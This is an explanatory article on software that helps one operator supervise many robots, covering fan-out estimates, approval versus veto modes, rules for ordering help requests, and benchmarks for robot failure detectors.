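# Automated triage and decision aids for operators supervising many robots

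## What triage software does for a person supervising many robots

Delivery robots, drones and driverless taxis mostly operate without anyone steering them, but each occasionally needs a person's help. One operator can supervise several remotely and answer their help requests, which are messages from a robot, or from software monitoring it, asking for human attention. Triage means deciding which requests come first, who handles them and which need no person at all. Software can do some or all of this. It is a decision aid when it only ranks, summarizes or recommends and leaves the decision to the operator. Some systems also resolve requests themselves.

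In a hypothetical case, an operator supervising eight sidewalk delivery robots receives three help requests within a minute. The first robot has stopped at a crossing where the traffic light is dark and needs confirmation that it may cross. The second is blocked by a van parked across the pavement. The third has a wheel caught in a tram track. A fourth robot sends no request, but its position estimate has drifted by a few metres, so it is driving along the road instead of the pavement at normal speed. Its tile on the operator's screen is green. An operator who answers requests in order of arrival will get to the robot in the tram track last and won't notice the one on the road.

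Real robots have produced both sorts of trouble. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis encountered more than 7,000 dead traffic lights in a day. The cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), those requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to congestion. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes the quiet sort of trouble in a 2019 deployment of two small humanoid robots at a university front desk. A rare bug froze the conversation while the robot's arms kept moving until somebody reset it. Once, the person in charge was in a meeting and nobody else was free, and the robot's joints were overheating by the time help came.

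### Five jobs

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the work a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to any degree, from low to high. For robot fleets it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into detecting a problem, ranking requests, summarizing a situation, proposing an answer and acting alone, because a product can be good at one of these and poor at another.

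Triage software can use a few fixed rules to detect which robots need attention. In an experiment with simulated robots in a maze, Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, put a warning beside a robot's button when it had reached its goal, had reached an object to pick up, was carrying an object with no order to leave, or was still in the maze with a minute left. No warning meant that the system assumed the robot was making progress, as the green tile did in the invented case. Newer detectors learn from data. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, ran twelve real robots with two people, one at the remote controls and one on the floor. At every control step, a trained model outputs a yes or a no on whether a person should take over, and a yes interrupts the robot's own actions. The person on the floor can also order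 a takeover by hand if the model misses a failure. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot learns when an alert is worth sending from its own progress and from how earlier interventions turned out. The paper leaves the case of several robots competing for one operator's attention to future work.

Ranking starts to matter once two requests are open. The software gives each request an urgency score, which estimates how much is lost for each unit of time the robot waits, and puts the highest at the top. Ranking rules range from simply serving the highest-scoring request first to elaborate scheduling models. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that the simple rule is optimal under narrow conditions. In the invented case, any sensible score would put the tram track above the van, but the robot on the road would not be ranked at all because there is no request to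 score.

An operator who opens a request still has to work out where the robot is, what it was doing and what went wrong. Software that summarizes replaces some of this work with a few lines of text or a short clip. If the summary mentions a stuck wheel but leaves out the tram track, the operator may give a careful answer to the wrong problem. Software that proposes suggests an answer, such as "reverse two metres and pass the van on the left", which the operator can accept, change or reject. Software that acts alone handles requests without a human answer and passes on those it cannot settle. Handling a request this way is called first-line resolution. Passing a request from software to an operator, or from an operator to a specialist, is called escalation.

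### Approval and veto

Software that falls between only proposing actions and acting alone can be designed to respond in either of two ways when the operator does nothing. Under approval, which engineers call management-by-consent, the robot waits to act until a person says yes. Under veto, or management-by-exception, the software announces an action and goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.

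Experiments have given mixed results on whether approval or veto works better. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies of one person controlling several uncrewed aircraft. In work by Ruff and colleagues with up to four aircraft, approval gave the best performance scores, the best situational awareness and the most trust. But approval sends every action through the operator, and the review reports that performance can drop sharply under approval as the workload grows. Earlier work by Cummings and Mitchell found that veto could improve performance in scheduling and carrying out high-level tasks.

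According to the review, veto is acceptable where time is short and the right action is clear, such as shutting down a reactor, but dangerous where the situation itself is uncertain. Its example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which ran in veto mode in the Iraq war and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had too little training and about 15 seconds to veto, using displays that were confusing and often wrong, so it is hard to call this human control in any useful sense. Approval can also fail. In one experiment in the review, operators got into the habit of accepting the aircraft's usually correct proposals and struck more things that were not targets. This is an example of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking.

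In a robot fleet, how well operator approval works depends largely on whether the robot can safely wait. A robot behind a van can wait ten minutes for approval, but one on a tram track has to move sooner. Waymo's confirmation checks worked much like approval, and the company judged them effective in smaller outages. After the San Francisco backlog, it began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This shortens the queue by moving decisions from the operator to the software, so it is an improvement only if the software decides well at those junctions.

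### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The usual argument for triage software is that it lets one operator run more robots. The number of robots one operator can run at once is called the fan-out. Researchers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to bring one robot back to acceptable work.

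Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed this formula:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, until it stalls or gets the next command. Researchers had first tried to measure neglect time by placing a simulated robot at a random spot with a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were much longer than in actual use because, as videotapes showed, users redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Neglect time therefore depends on the user's trust as well as on the robot.

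The two durations are related. If a robot keeps working during some share of the interaction, activity time equals that share of the interaction time plus the neglect time. A car moves almost all the time that its driver is steering, and nobody can neglect it for long, so the formula gives about one car per driver. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for months, so its fan-out is very high. If the robot works through the whole interaction, the formula becomes:

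fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that has the operator's attention at the moment. Crandall and Cummings credit this version to Olsen and Goodrich, and they compare it with a later one that adds waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time is the time between a robot needing attention and getting it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) divides it into time in the queue, while the operator is busy with another robot, and time when the operator has not noticed the problem.

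Suppose a robot runs for 300 seconds between interactions (its neglect time), each interaction takes 30 seconds, and a robot waits 20 seconds on average for the operator. The fan-out is then 300/50 + 1, or 7 robots. Without the waiting time, it would be 11. If an aid cuts interaction time to 20 seconds and waiting time to 10, the fan-out rises to 300/30 + 1, or 11 robots. To get the same gain by improving only the robots, neglect time would have to rise from 300 to 500 seconds.

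Triage functions save time in different ways. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing a robot, reorienting to its situation, solving its problem and entering the command. Ranking shortens the choice, summaries shorten the reorientation, and a proposed answer can shorten the last two steps. Detection shortens the time before anyone notices that a robot needs help. First-line resolution handles the request without the operator, so it appears in the formula as longer neglect time.

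### What the formula leaves out

With the four extra robots in the example, waiting would probably not stay at 10 seconds, because it depends on how many robots share the operator. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tabulates the times from the maze experiment, in which twelve people each ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Average waiting rose from 8.7 seconds with two robots to 67.6 seconds with eight, while interaction time barely changed. The teams did best with four to six robots. The formula without waiting predicted between 2.45 and 4.32 robots, depending on which team size supplied the measurements. With waiting included, the tabulated averages give about 1.6 to 1.8 robots for every team size, which is consistent but much too low.

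Cummings and Mitchell present their version as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could control. In their simulation, adding waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent. It fell by 36 percent even in a highly automated veto system, where the remaining delay came from operators not noticing that a vehicle needed them. They also cite studies in which performance suffers once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the worked example, the operator is busy 60 percent of the time with 7 robots and 67 percent with 11, so the aid has used up most of the margin below 70 percent. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 non-military studies and found few that looked for the point where another robot stops helping. The reported limits were six and nine robots.

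Averages also hide surges in requests. A fleet that sends one request every few minutes on a normal day can send dozens at once during a power outage. Per-robot averages don't show how robots affect one another, either. A commentary on the San Francisco outage from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first.

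The formula's largest omission is the effect of wrong answers. It measures only time, so a wrong answer given in 20 seconds raises the fan-out exactly as much as a right one. Seven robots on the example's 350-second cycle need about 72 answers an hour, and eleven on a 330-second cycle need 120. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, errors rise from 0.7 to 1.2 an hour simply because there are more robots. If the faster pace also doubles the error rate, they reach 2.4. Whether the aid is worth having depends on what an error does, which could be anything from delivering a parcel late to sending a robot in front of a tram. A mild form of this problem appeared in the maze experiment, where teams of six and eight collected about three more objects than teams of two but also lost more robots. Crandall and Cummings conclude that the best team size depends on what an object is worth relative to a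 robot.

### Misses and false alarms

Detection software can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real problem that the software does not flag, or ranks too low for anyone to see in time. A false alarm occurs when the software flags something that needs no attention. How often an operator encounters each error depends heavily on how rare real problems are.

Suppose software runs 10,000 checks a day on a fleet, and 10 of them coincide with a real emergency. If it catches 90 percent of emergencies and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy checks, it raises 9 true flags and about 200 false ones, and misses one emergency. Only about one in 23 flags is real, even though the detector sounds accurate. If each flag takes 30 seconds to check, the operator spends about an hour and three quarters a day on them, including less than five minutes on real emergencies. The operator can also miss a true flag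 among a hundred false ones.

An unflagged emergency is a silent failure if the robot carries on and nothing on the operator's screen shows that anything is wrong. Silent failures also distort the measured fan-out. In the maze experiment, a robot's neglect time ran until it reached its goal or the operator returned to it, so the clock would keep running for a robot driving on the wrong side of the kerb. A fleet with many silent failures can therefore appear to need very little supervision.

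Adjusting the detector reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter setting might halve the false flags to 100 but catch 8 emergencies instead of 9, which doubles the silent failures. Test results also need care, because the share of flags that are real depends on how common failures are. On a test set in which half of the 10,000 cases are failures, the detector at its original setting would raise 4,500 true flags and 100 false ones, so 98 percent of its flags would be real.

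Several kinds of evidence bear on whether triage software lets one person safely supervise more robots. Mathematical models and simulations can show which ranking rule is best if their assumptions hold. Benchmark tests measure how often software detects a failure or suggests a sound fix without an operator, and experiments with people show what operators do with the advice. Companies describe their working fleets but choose what to publish. Incident reports explain single failures in detail but provide little evidence of how common they are. Hospitals and airlines have used urgency scores and alarms for much longer, and their experience shows what happens once such tools are no longer new, although patients and aircraft differ from delivery robots.

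## Mathematical models and simulations of which robot to help first

The simplest rules for ordering help requests use only timing, while the most elaborate simulate the whole fleet. Rules that take more into account require someone to supply more numbers, and errors in those numbers can do more harm than a poor choice of rule.

### Ordering the queue

Suppose three robots have stopped and asked for help in the order A, B, C. Robot A loses 6 units a minute and needs 2 minutes of the operator's time. B loses 2 units a minute and needs half a minute. C loses 10 units a minute and needs 5 minutes. The units could be money or minutes of delay to other people. Each robot keeps losing until the operator has finished with it.

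First come, first served needs only the arrival times. The operator finishes A after 2 minutes (12 units lost), B after 2.5 minutes (5 units) and C after 7.5 minutes (75 units), for a total of 92.

Shortest job first also needs an estimate of each handling time, the interaction time for that one request. The order becomes B, A, C and the total falls to 91. The rule ignores how important each request is, so a trivial ten-second request goes ahead of a one-minute emergency.

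Another method sorts robots by the estimated time until they have to stop. Zheng and colleagues proposed this for mobile robots in 2013, according to *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A robot that will run out of clear path in 30 seconds comes before one with four minutes left. This helps with robots that are still moving, but A, B and C have all stopped, so they tie. The method also doesn't account for where a robot stops, so a stop in an empty car park ranks the same as one on a level crossing.

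Sorting by expected loss per minute uses the urgency score directly. The software multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. C's score of 10 might come from a one-in-six chance that it is on a tram line, losing 60 units a minute, and a five-in-six chance that it is losing nothing. Helping the highest-scoring robot first gives the order C, A, B and loses 107 units, which is worse than first come, first served, because two robots wait five minutes while the operator helps C.

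Smith's rule fixes this by dividing the loss per minute by the handling time. A scores 6/2 = 3, B scores 2/0.5 = 4 and C scores 10/5 = 2, so the order is B, A, C.

Comparing two neighbours in the queue shows why the division works. Helping A before C makes C wait 2 extra minutes, which loses 20 units. Helping C before A makes A wait 5 extra minutes, which loses 30. Helping the robot with the higher ratio first always loses less, so swapping neighbours until no swap helps produces the best order. The argument assumes that every request is already open, every loss runs at a constant rate and every number is right. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, which traces the rule to a 1956 paper by Smith, studies software agents that share one person and adds the conditions that every open question needs the human and that no agent has other work to do in the meantime.

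### What one misjudged urgency costs

Now suppose that C really is on the tram line and loses 60 units a minute, but the software still scores it at 10.

| Rule, using the software's score of 10 for C | Order | Total if C loses 10 a minute | Total if C loses 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | 92 | 467 |
| Shortest job first | B, A, C | 91 | 466 |
| Highest loss per minute first | C, A, B | 107 | 357 |
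| Smith's rule | B, A, C | 91 | 466 |

With the correct figure, Smith's rule would have given the order C, B, A, with a total weighted delay of 356. The misjudgment adds 110 to that total. C waits 2.5 minutes longer, which adds 150, and A and B together save 40 by going first.

When the scores are right, the six possible orders of these three robots give total losses between 91 and 107, so the best rule reduces the loss by at most 16 units compared with the worst order. One wrong score adds almost seven times that much. A good rule would save more in a longer queue with more varied requests, but that queue would also contain more scores that could be wrong.

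Small errors in C's score do no harm here, because C would have to lose more than 15 units a minute before the order should change, and more than 20 before it should go first. Overestimating C also does less harm than underestimating it. If the software scored C at 60 when it was really losing 10, the operator would serve the robots in the order C, B, A and lose 106 units instead of 91. That is an extra loss of 15 units, compared with 110 for the underestimate. This is a reason to choose the higher score when uncertain, although inflating every score would not help the operator choose between robots.

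Checking a robot before ranking sometimes reduces the total loss. If C's score of 10 accurately averages a one-in-six chance of 60 and a five-in-six chance of 0, then B, A, C is the right order on the information available, but it loses 110 extra units in one case out of six, or about 18 units per case on average. An operator who first spends 15 seconds looking through C's camera delays three robots that together lose 18 units a minute on average. That delay loses 4.5 units, about a quarter of what the check saves. None of the rules in the table include this check, because they only sort the scores they have.

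A constant loss per minute also describes some emergencies poorly, because it cannot represent a deadline. A robot stuck on a tram line may lose nothing until the tram comes. If C is on the line and the tram is due in six minutes, the order B, A, C frees it after 7.5 minutes, which is too late, while B, C, A frees it after 5.5.

### Sending the operator to robots that are still working

The sorting rules apply only once a robot needs help. With a model of how robots behave when left alone, an operator can also decide to visit a robot before it gets stuck, or to leave alone one that will recover without help.

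Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, built such a model for the simulated maze from Crandall and Cummings's earlier experiment. Each mission lasts eight minutes, and the score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots left inside. In a study with 16 people, most of those running eight robots sent too many into the maze and had to call some back without an object in the last minute. Only three people left some of their robots unused.

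The researchers used records of this play to estimate how a robot's state changes while the operator attends to it, how it changes while the operator is elsewhere, how long the operator takes to pick a robot and which robot the operator picks. They then simulated the mission under other rankings, changing only the choice of robot. Each ranking was a priority order over four robot states, such as lacking a destination, with robots making good progress always last. Four states have 24 possible orders, and the order could change every minute, so there were 24⁸ candidates, or about 110 billion. The researchers searched for a good one with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, alters and recombines the better candidates in a small population.

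The winning ranking put less weight on correcting routes in the middle of the mission and gave low priority to sending robots in during the last three minutes. The simulation predicted that operators who followed it would score nearly three points more, collect over one extra object, and lose fewer than half as many robots.

Twelve new people then ran eight robots in each of three modes. They chose robots unaided, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a "Next" button that gave them the top-ranked robot. The predicted gain did not appear. Scores were lowest with the button, though the differences between modes were not statistically significant, and twelve people are too few to rule out a small benefit.

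The researchers traced part of the failure to a computer upgrade that had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, cutting the average time for a visual search task from 20 seconds to 15. When they corrected for this, the model still predicted too many objects. People using the button spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each robot than people choosing for themselves, apparently because they sometimes had to work out what was happening to a robot they had not picked. Once the researchers entered these longer times, the predictions matched the results. The model had described the maze well enough, but it assumed that a new ranking would not change interaction times. Operators can lose the time an aid saves them in choosing a robot because they then have to reorient themselves.

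A simulation of this kind has to be redone whenever the fleet changes. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, instead calculate a number for each robot separately. Their method treats the robots like the slot machines in a "restless bandit" problem, where a gambler can play only a few machines at a time and the machines keep changing while nobody plays them. Each robot travels through a series of waypoints and is either moving or stuck at each one. The method requires the probabilities that a robot will move on, get stuck or get free in the next time step, with and without an operator's help.

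Calculating the best assignment for the whole fleet soon becomes impossible as robots are added. A robot with seven waypoints can be in 15 states, counting the finish, so four such robots have about 50,000 joint states and 25 have more than 10²⁹. Dahiya and colleagues avoid this by considering each robot separately and adding a hypothetical penalty for each time step of an operator's help. A robot's index is the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good, and the operators help the robots with the highest indices. A robot that is still moving can outrank one that is stuck if a little help now would save enough later.

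The index makes sense only if a higher fee never turns a robot that should be left alone into one worth helping. The paper gives a test for this property. Robots always pass it when the operator can drive a confused robot straight to its next waypoint. When the operator has to reset a stuck robot first, they pass if robots do not get stuck too often and resets work often enough. Of 1,000 randomly generated problems, between 940 and 999 had the property, depending on how much weight the calculation gave to future outcomes.

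In simulations small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index came within a factor of 1.13 of the lowest possible cost. In larger fleets it beat every simpler method tested. With nine robots and three operators, it took under two microseconds to choose, while a method that looks two steps ahead took 62 seconds.

The gain for a real fleet is harder to estimate. The weakest comparison method picks a stuck robot at random, and none of the methods is Smith's rule or first come, first served, so the simulations do not measure the gain over a sensibly sorted queue. The simulated robots also needed a great deal of help, with a 20 to 50 percent chance of getting stuck at every time step in some zones of the map.

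The problem is hard even when every duration is known in advance. Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, studied robots that can finish every task alone but finish some faster with an operator, and looked for the schedule that completes all the missions soonest. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. Exact optimization took about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each and almost five minutes for three robots with 15 tasks each. In a live fleet, the situation would often change before the answer arrived. Their practical method builds a schedule greedily and then removes the tasks that block improvements.

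### Learning the score from data

If nobody can write down the costs and probabilities, software can try to learn which robots to help first, though the results depend on what it learns from.

Hoque and colleagues study fleets of robots that share one control program, which learns by imitating what operators do each time they take over a robot. Their method, Fleet-DAgger, calculates a priority for each robot at every time step and sends free operators to the robots with the highest priority. Operators stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't jump back and forth, and a robot with priority zero gets no help even if an operator is free.

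The preferred priority function ranks robots that have failed and need a reset first, then robots whose control program is uncertain what to do, and then robots that a learned estimator rates as likely to fail soon. For an initial period, however, it leaves failed robots idle because the operators' time is better spent on teaching. Leaving them idle may be sensible in a laboratory, but it is hard to imagine doing so on a public road.

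The simulations had 100 robots and 10 supervisors, all simulated, on three tasks: a walking humanoid, a walking four-legged robot and a hand turning a cube. They measured return on human effort, roughly the fleet's successes divided by the time supervisors spent. The preferred function had a higher return than the alternatives, by up to 8.8 times, and completed more tasks during training. On the cube task, however, it caused more failures than most of the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the robots were still so poor at this task that resetting them promptly only gave them more chances to drop the cube.

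In a further test of what the robots had learned, described in an appendix, supervisors only reset robots that had failed. On the cube task, robots trained under random assignment of supervisors succeeded about 7,400 times, against 6,000 for those trained under the preferred function. On the humanoid task, the preferred function did slightly better, by 771 to 746. Much of the benefit of the ranking therefore seems to come from the help robots get at the time, and it is less clear that the ranking helps them learn more.

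The advantage also shrank with real equipment. When two members of the research team helped four robot arms push blocks, the preferred function led by a small margin. One reason the researchers give is that a person may choose freely between two equally good pushes, so a program that imitates both looks uncertain even though it needs no help.

*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) learns from the operator which robot to help first. The operator starts with four robots, few enough to watch all at once, and the software records which one the operator takes over at each moment. It then learns to score each robot's state so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible. It assumes that the probability of choosing a robot is e raised to that robot's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each robot's score. For example, the operator would choose robots with scores of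 2, 1 and 0 about 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. With twelve robots, the software scores them all and switches the operator to the one with the highest score.

A model that learns from an operator's choices of which robot to help can do much better if it treats each choice as a comparison, because an unchosen robot may also be in trouble, only less so. A simpler method labels all unchosen robots as fine, including those in trouble. In a simulation with an artificial operator whose true preferences were known, the comparison method identified the operator's top robot 79 percent of the time, and the simpler method did so 32 percent of the time.

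Swamy and colleagues then tested the software on twelve people, who guided robots through a video-game maze with hazards and health packs. With twelve robots, people performed significantly better when the software switched them to a robot every 15 time steps than when they chose for themselves. Participants also rated the task easier with the software, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale against 2.9 unaided. They felt more successful too, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once they saw their actual scores. In a small demonstration on hardware, one of the researchers drove up to three wheeled robots around a track and did better when the software chose which robot to drive.

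Participants in an early trial of Scaled Autonomy disliked highlighted suggestions, which confused them, and preferred automatic switching. In Crandall and colleagues' study, however, eight of the twelve participants liked the highlighted version best, and eight liked the "Next" button least. The difference may come partly from how each system ranks the robots. Scaled Autonomy copies the operator's own choices, so it tends to send operators where they would have gone anyway, whereas 75 percent of participants in Crandall and colleagues' maze task did not consider the computed recommendations ideal or important. The tasks also differed, and neither study can separate the effect of the task from that of the ranking.

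Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that software that copies an operator can at best match that person's priorities, even when they are poor. Habits formed with four robots may also be wrong for twelve. For example, an operator with time to spare can visit a robot just to be safe, and a score learned from those visits will keep recommending them to a much busier operator.

### Whether to ask at all

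Some researchers let robots decide whether to join the queue for the operator's help, because a shorter queue means less waiting for the robots in it. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) simulated boats that monitor water quality. A boat might have a low battery, or be about to cross a dangerous area or lose its connection. Without help, these problems ended in failure 90, 40 and 20 percent of the time, respectively. Each boat learned by trial and error when to ask the operator for help and when to try to cope alone, based on its problem, its remaining tasks and the length of the queue.

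The learned policies cut boats' idle time by up to 68 percent, compared with boats that always joined a first-come queue. The figure depends on rewards the researchers set and tuned by hand. A boat received 1 for getting help, minus the time it took, 0.3 for coping alone, and a penalty for failing that was scaled from −2. In their model, a failure mainly means extra repair time for the operator. Where a failure could injure someone, the penalty would have to be far larger, and the boats would presumably ask for help far more often.

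*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has the fullest treatment of this choice, though for software agents that handle office tasks. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it in old records, ask the human, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose the records have a 60 percent chance of containing the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21 percent, then 14, then 8. At some point asking becomes better than searching again.

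One counterintuitive result is that an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking sooner, because the human can answer while the agent works. An agent may also keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, in which case the human loses only the time taken by the notification. Similarly, a delivery robot stuck behind a parked van could cancel its request for help when the van drives off.

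The paper also shows that no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer depends on all the others. For example, suppose an operator answers one request a minute. Robot X can do useful work for two more minutes and then loses 3 units a minute until it gets its answer. Robot Y is stuck now and loses 2 units a minute. The operator should help Y and then X, which loses 2 units in total. Now robot V arrives, stuck and losing 10 units a minute. The best order becomes V, X, Y, which reverses the order of X and Y. A score recalculated every minute could find the best order in this case, but the paper shows that no such score does so in every case.

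The Pairwise Coordination Policy calculates exactly how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and adds up these delays. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 percent above the optimum and 18 to 31 percent below that of three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks.

Applying this model to robots would introduce risks that it leaves out. In the model, a failed search uses only an agent's time and computing, but a robot that tries to free itself can make its position worse. The model also assumes that an agent always knows when a search has succeeded. A robot that wrongly concludes its problem is solved would withdraw its request and disappear from the operator's list even though it still needs help.

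### What the models take for granted

Nearly all of these methods need the costs and probabilities as inputs. Dahiya and colleagues suggest estimating them from past records, which should work for common events, but there are few records of rare and dangerous ones. Fleet-DAgger's failure estimator started from about 20,000 recorded steps for each task, which included 376 failures for the humanoid but only 47 for the hand, even though those robots failed often. A fleet that has never had a robot hit by a tram has no data on the loss that matters most, and the example of robot C suggests that underestimating that loss would be the more harmful error.

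The methods also mostly treat robots as independent. Suppose robot C is blocking robot A, so that A keeps losing 6 units a minute until the operator has cleared both. With C's loss back at 10 units a minute, the order B, A, C now loses 121 units instead of 91, while B, C, A loses 101. Smith's rule still picks B, A, C, even though every number it uses is correct. The same problem arises whenever robots block one another, as some of the robotaxis in San Francisco did. A power cut also breaks the assumption of independence, because it stops many robots together.

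Simulated operators always follow the ranking, and in Fleet-DAgger they also switch between robots instantly and understand every situation perfectly. In the maze, real operators' choices matched the ranking about 60 percent of the time when recommendations were highlighted, compared with 50 percent when they saw no recommendations and 30 percent for random picking. Even with the "Next" button, three of the twelve rejected some of the robots it offered. Ignoring the ranking did no visible harm, since scores were no better when people had to follow it. Several people said the highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed, which may be a more realistic benefit than perfect scheduling. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators rather than dictate to them.

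The hardest assumption to drop is that the software knows each robot's true state. Dahiya and colleagues assume that it can detect at every step whether a robot is moving or stuck. Raeissi and Farinelli assume that a boat detects its own problems, without addressing how. Fleet-DAgger can flag a robot that is uncertain or looks likely to fail, but a robot that is confidently wrong may score low on both measures. Suppose the example also had a robot D, driving along the road and losing 60 units a minute while reporting normal progress. By the time the operator had dealt with B, A and C in the best order, D would have lost 450 units, compared with 91 for the other three combined, and would still not be in the queue.

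## Benchmark tests of software that detects robot failures

Robot D never joins the queue because no software has detected that it is driving along the road. Most published detection rates for robot failures come from robot arms in laboratories and simulators, not delivery fleets. The arms run learned control programs, called policies, which researchers train mostly on human demonstrations. A policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a short sequence of movements, then repeats this until the job is done or time runs out. Newer policies, called vision-language-action models, also take an instruction in words. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for these models, reports success rates of 80 to 90 percent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 percent on new ones for the models themselves.

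In most of the tests, a robot attempts a task many times, and each attempt, or run, counts as a success or a failure. The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the detector raises an alarm at any point. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does so.

### Four signals

The simplest detectors raise an alarm when a robot stops making progress or a sensor reading passes a limit. A delivery robot might trigger an alarm when it has not moved for a minute, or when a motor draws far more current than usual. The warnings in the maze experiment used rules of this kind. Such rules are easy to build and understand, but each covers only a problem that somebody anticipated, and a rule about lack of progress can't trigger an alarm until the robot has lost time.

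Benchmarks can also greatly overstate how well a time limit detects failures. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues to the benchmark's time limit. A detector that only counted elapsed time would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before comparing detectors on LIBERO.

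The second signal is disagreement among a policy's sampled actions. Many policies generate movements with some randomness, so software can sample several movements for the same situation and compare them. Their spread can mislead when several movements are equally good, as with the pushes in the Fleet-DAgger trial. If five samples pass an obstacle on the left and five on the right, the spread is large even though there are only two clear plans. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter.

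*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much a robot's plans disagree over time. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one, and a robot that keeps changing its plan will show large differences between them. The paper's measure, STAC, adds up these differences during the run. STAC is slow because it needs many samples. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that STAC took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, against about 0.04 seconds for that paper's own method.

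FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, uses the third signal, which comes from a policy's features, the numbers it computes from its camera images to choose a movement. The method learns what these features look like in successful runs and gives unfamiliar ones a high score. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, combines a similar check with the entropy measure. For this check, a small network trained only on successful runs learns to copy the output of a second, randomly initialized network. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar scenes, so its error serves as the score.

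The detector in *SAFE* learns from both failed and successful runs. In some policies, failed runs from different tasks produce similar internal features, so a small network can learn to recognize failure in general. Each training run must be labeled as a success or failure, but the time of failure isn't needed. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step.

The fourth signal comes from a general-purpose vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Agia and colleagues gave one a description of the task, the frames so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. With a single image, the model flagged every run, including the successes. With video, it flagged 9 percent of the successes in one simulated task. GPT-4o, the model they used in 2024, took 14 seconds on average to answer, so they used it to detect failures that develop slowly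 and used STAC to detect erratic ones. They call the combination Sentinel.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

All the detectors except the vision-language model produce a score and alert the operator when it exceeds a threshold. Most recent detectors set this threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past runs to keep errors below a chosen rate.

Suppose a robot has completed 19 successful runs, and the software has recorded the highest failure score in each. The top three are 0.58, 0.61 and 0.74. The engineers want false alarms in at most 10 percent of successful runs. They add one to the number of runs and multiply by 0.9, which gives 18, so they set the threshold at the 18th-lowest score, 0.61. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th among the 20 runs. The top two ranks are above the threshold,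 so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10 percent.

A stricter target requires more successful runs. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the same rule sets the threshold at the highest score, 0.74. A 1 percent rate would require the 20th-lowest score, but there are only 19, so the engineers would need at least 99 successful runs. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues each calibrated their real-robot detectors on only ten successful runs per task. Setting the threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

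The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Both groups note that a guarantee about detecting failures would require calibrating on failed runs, which are dangerous to produce and too varied to collect in full.

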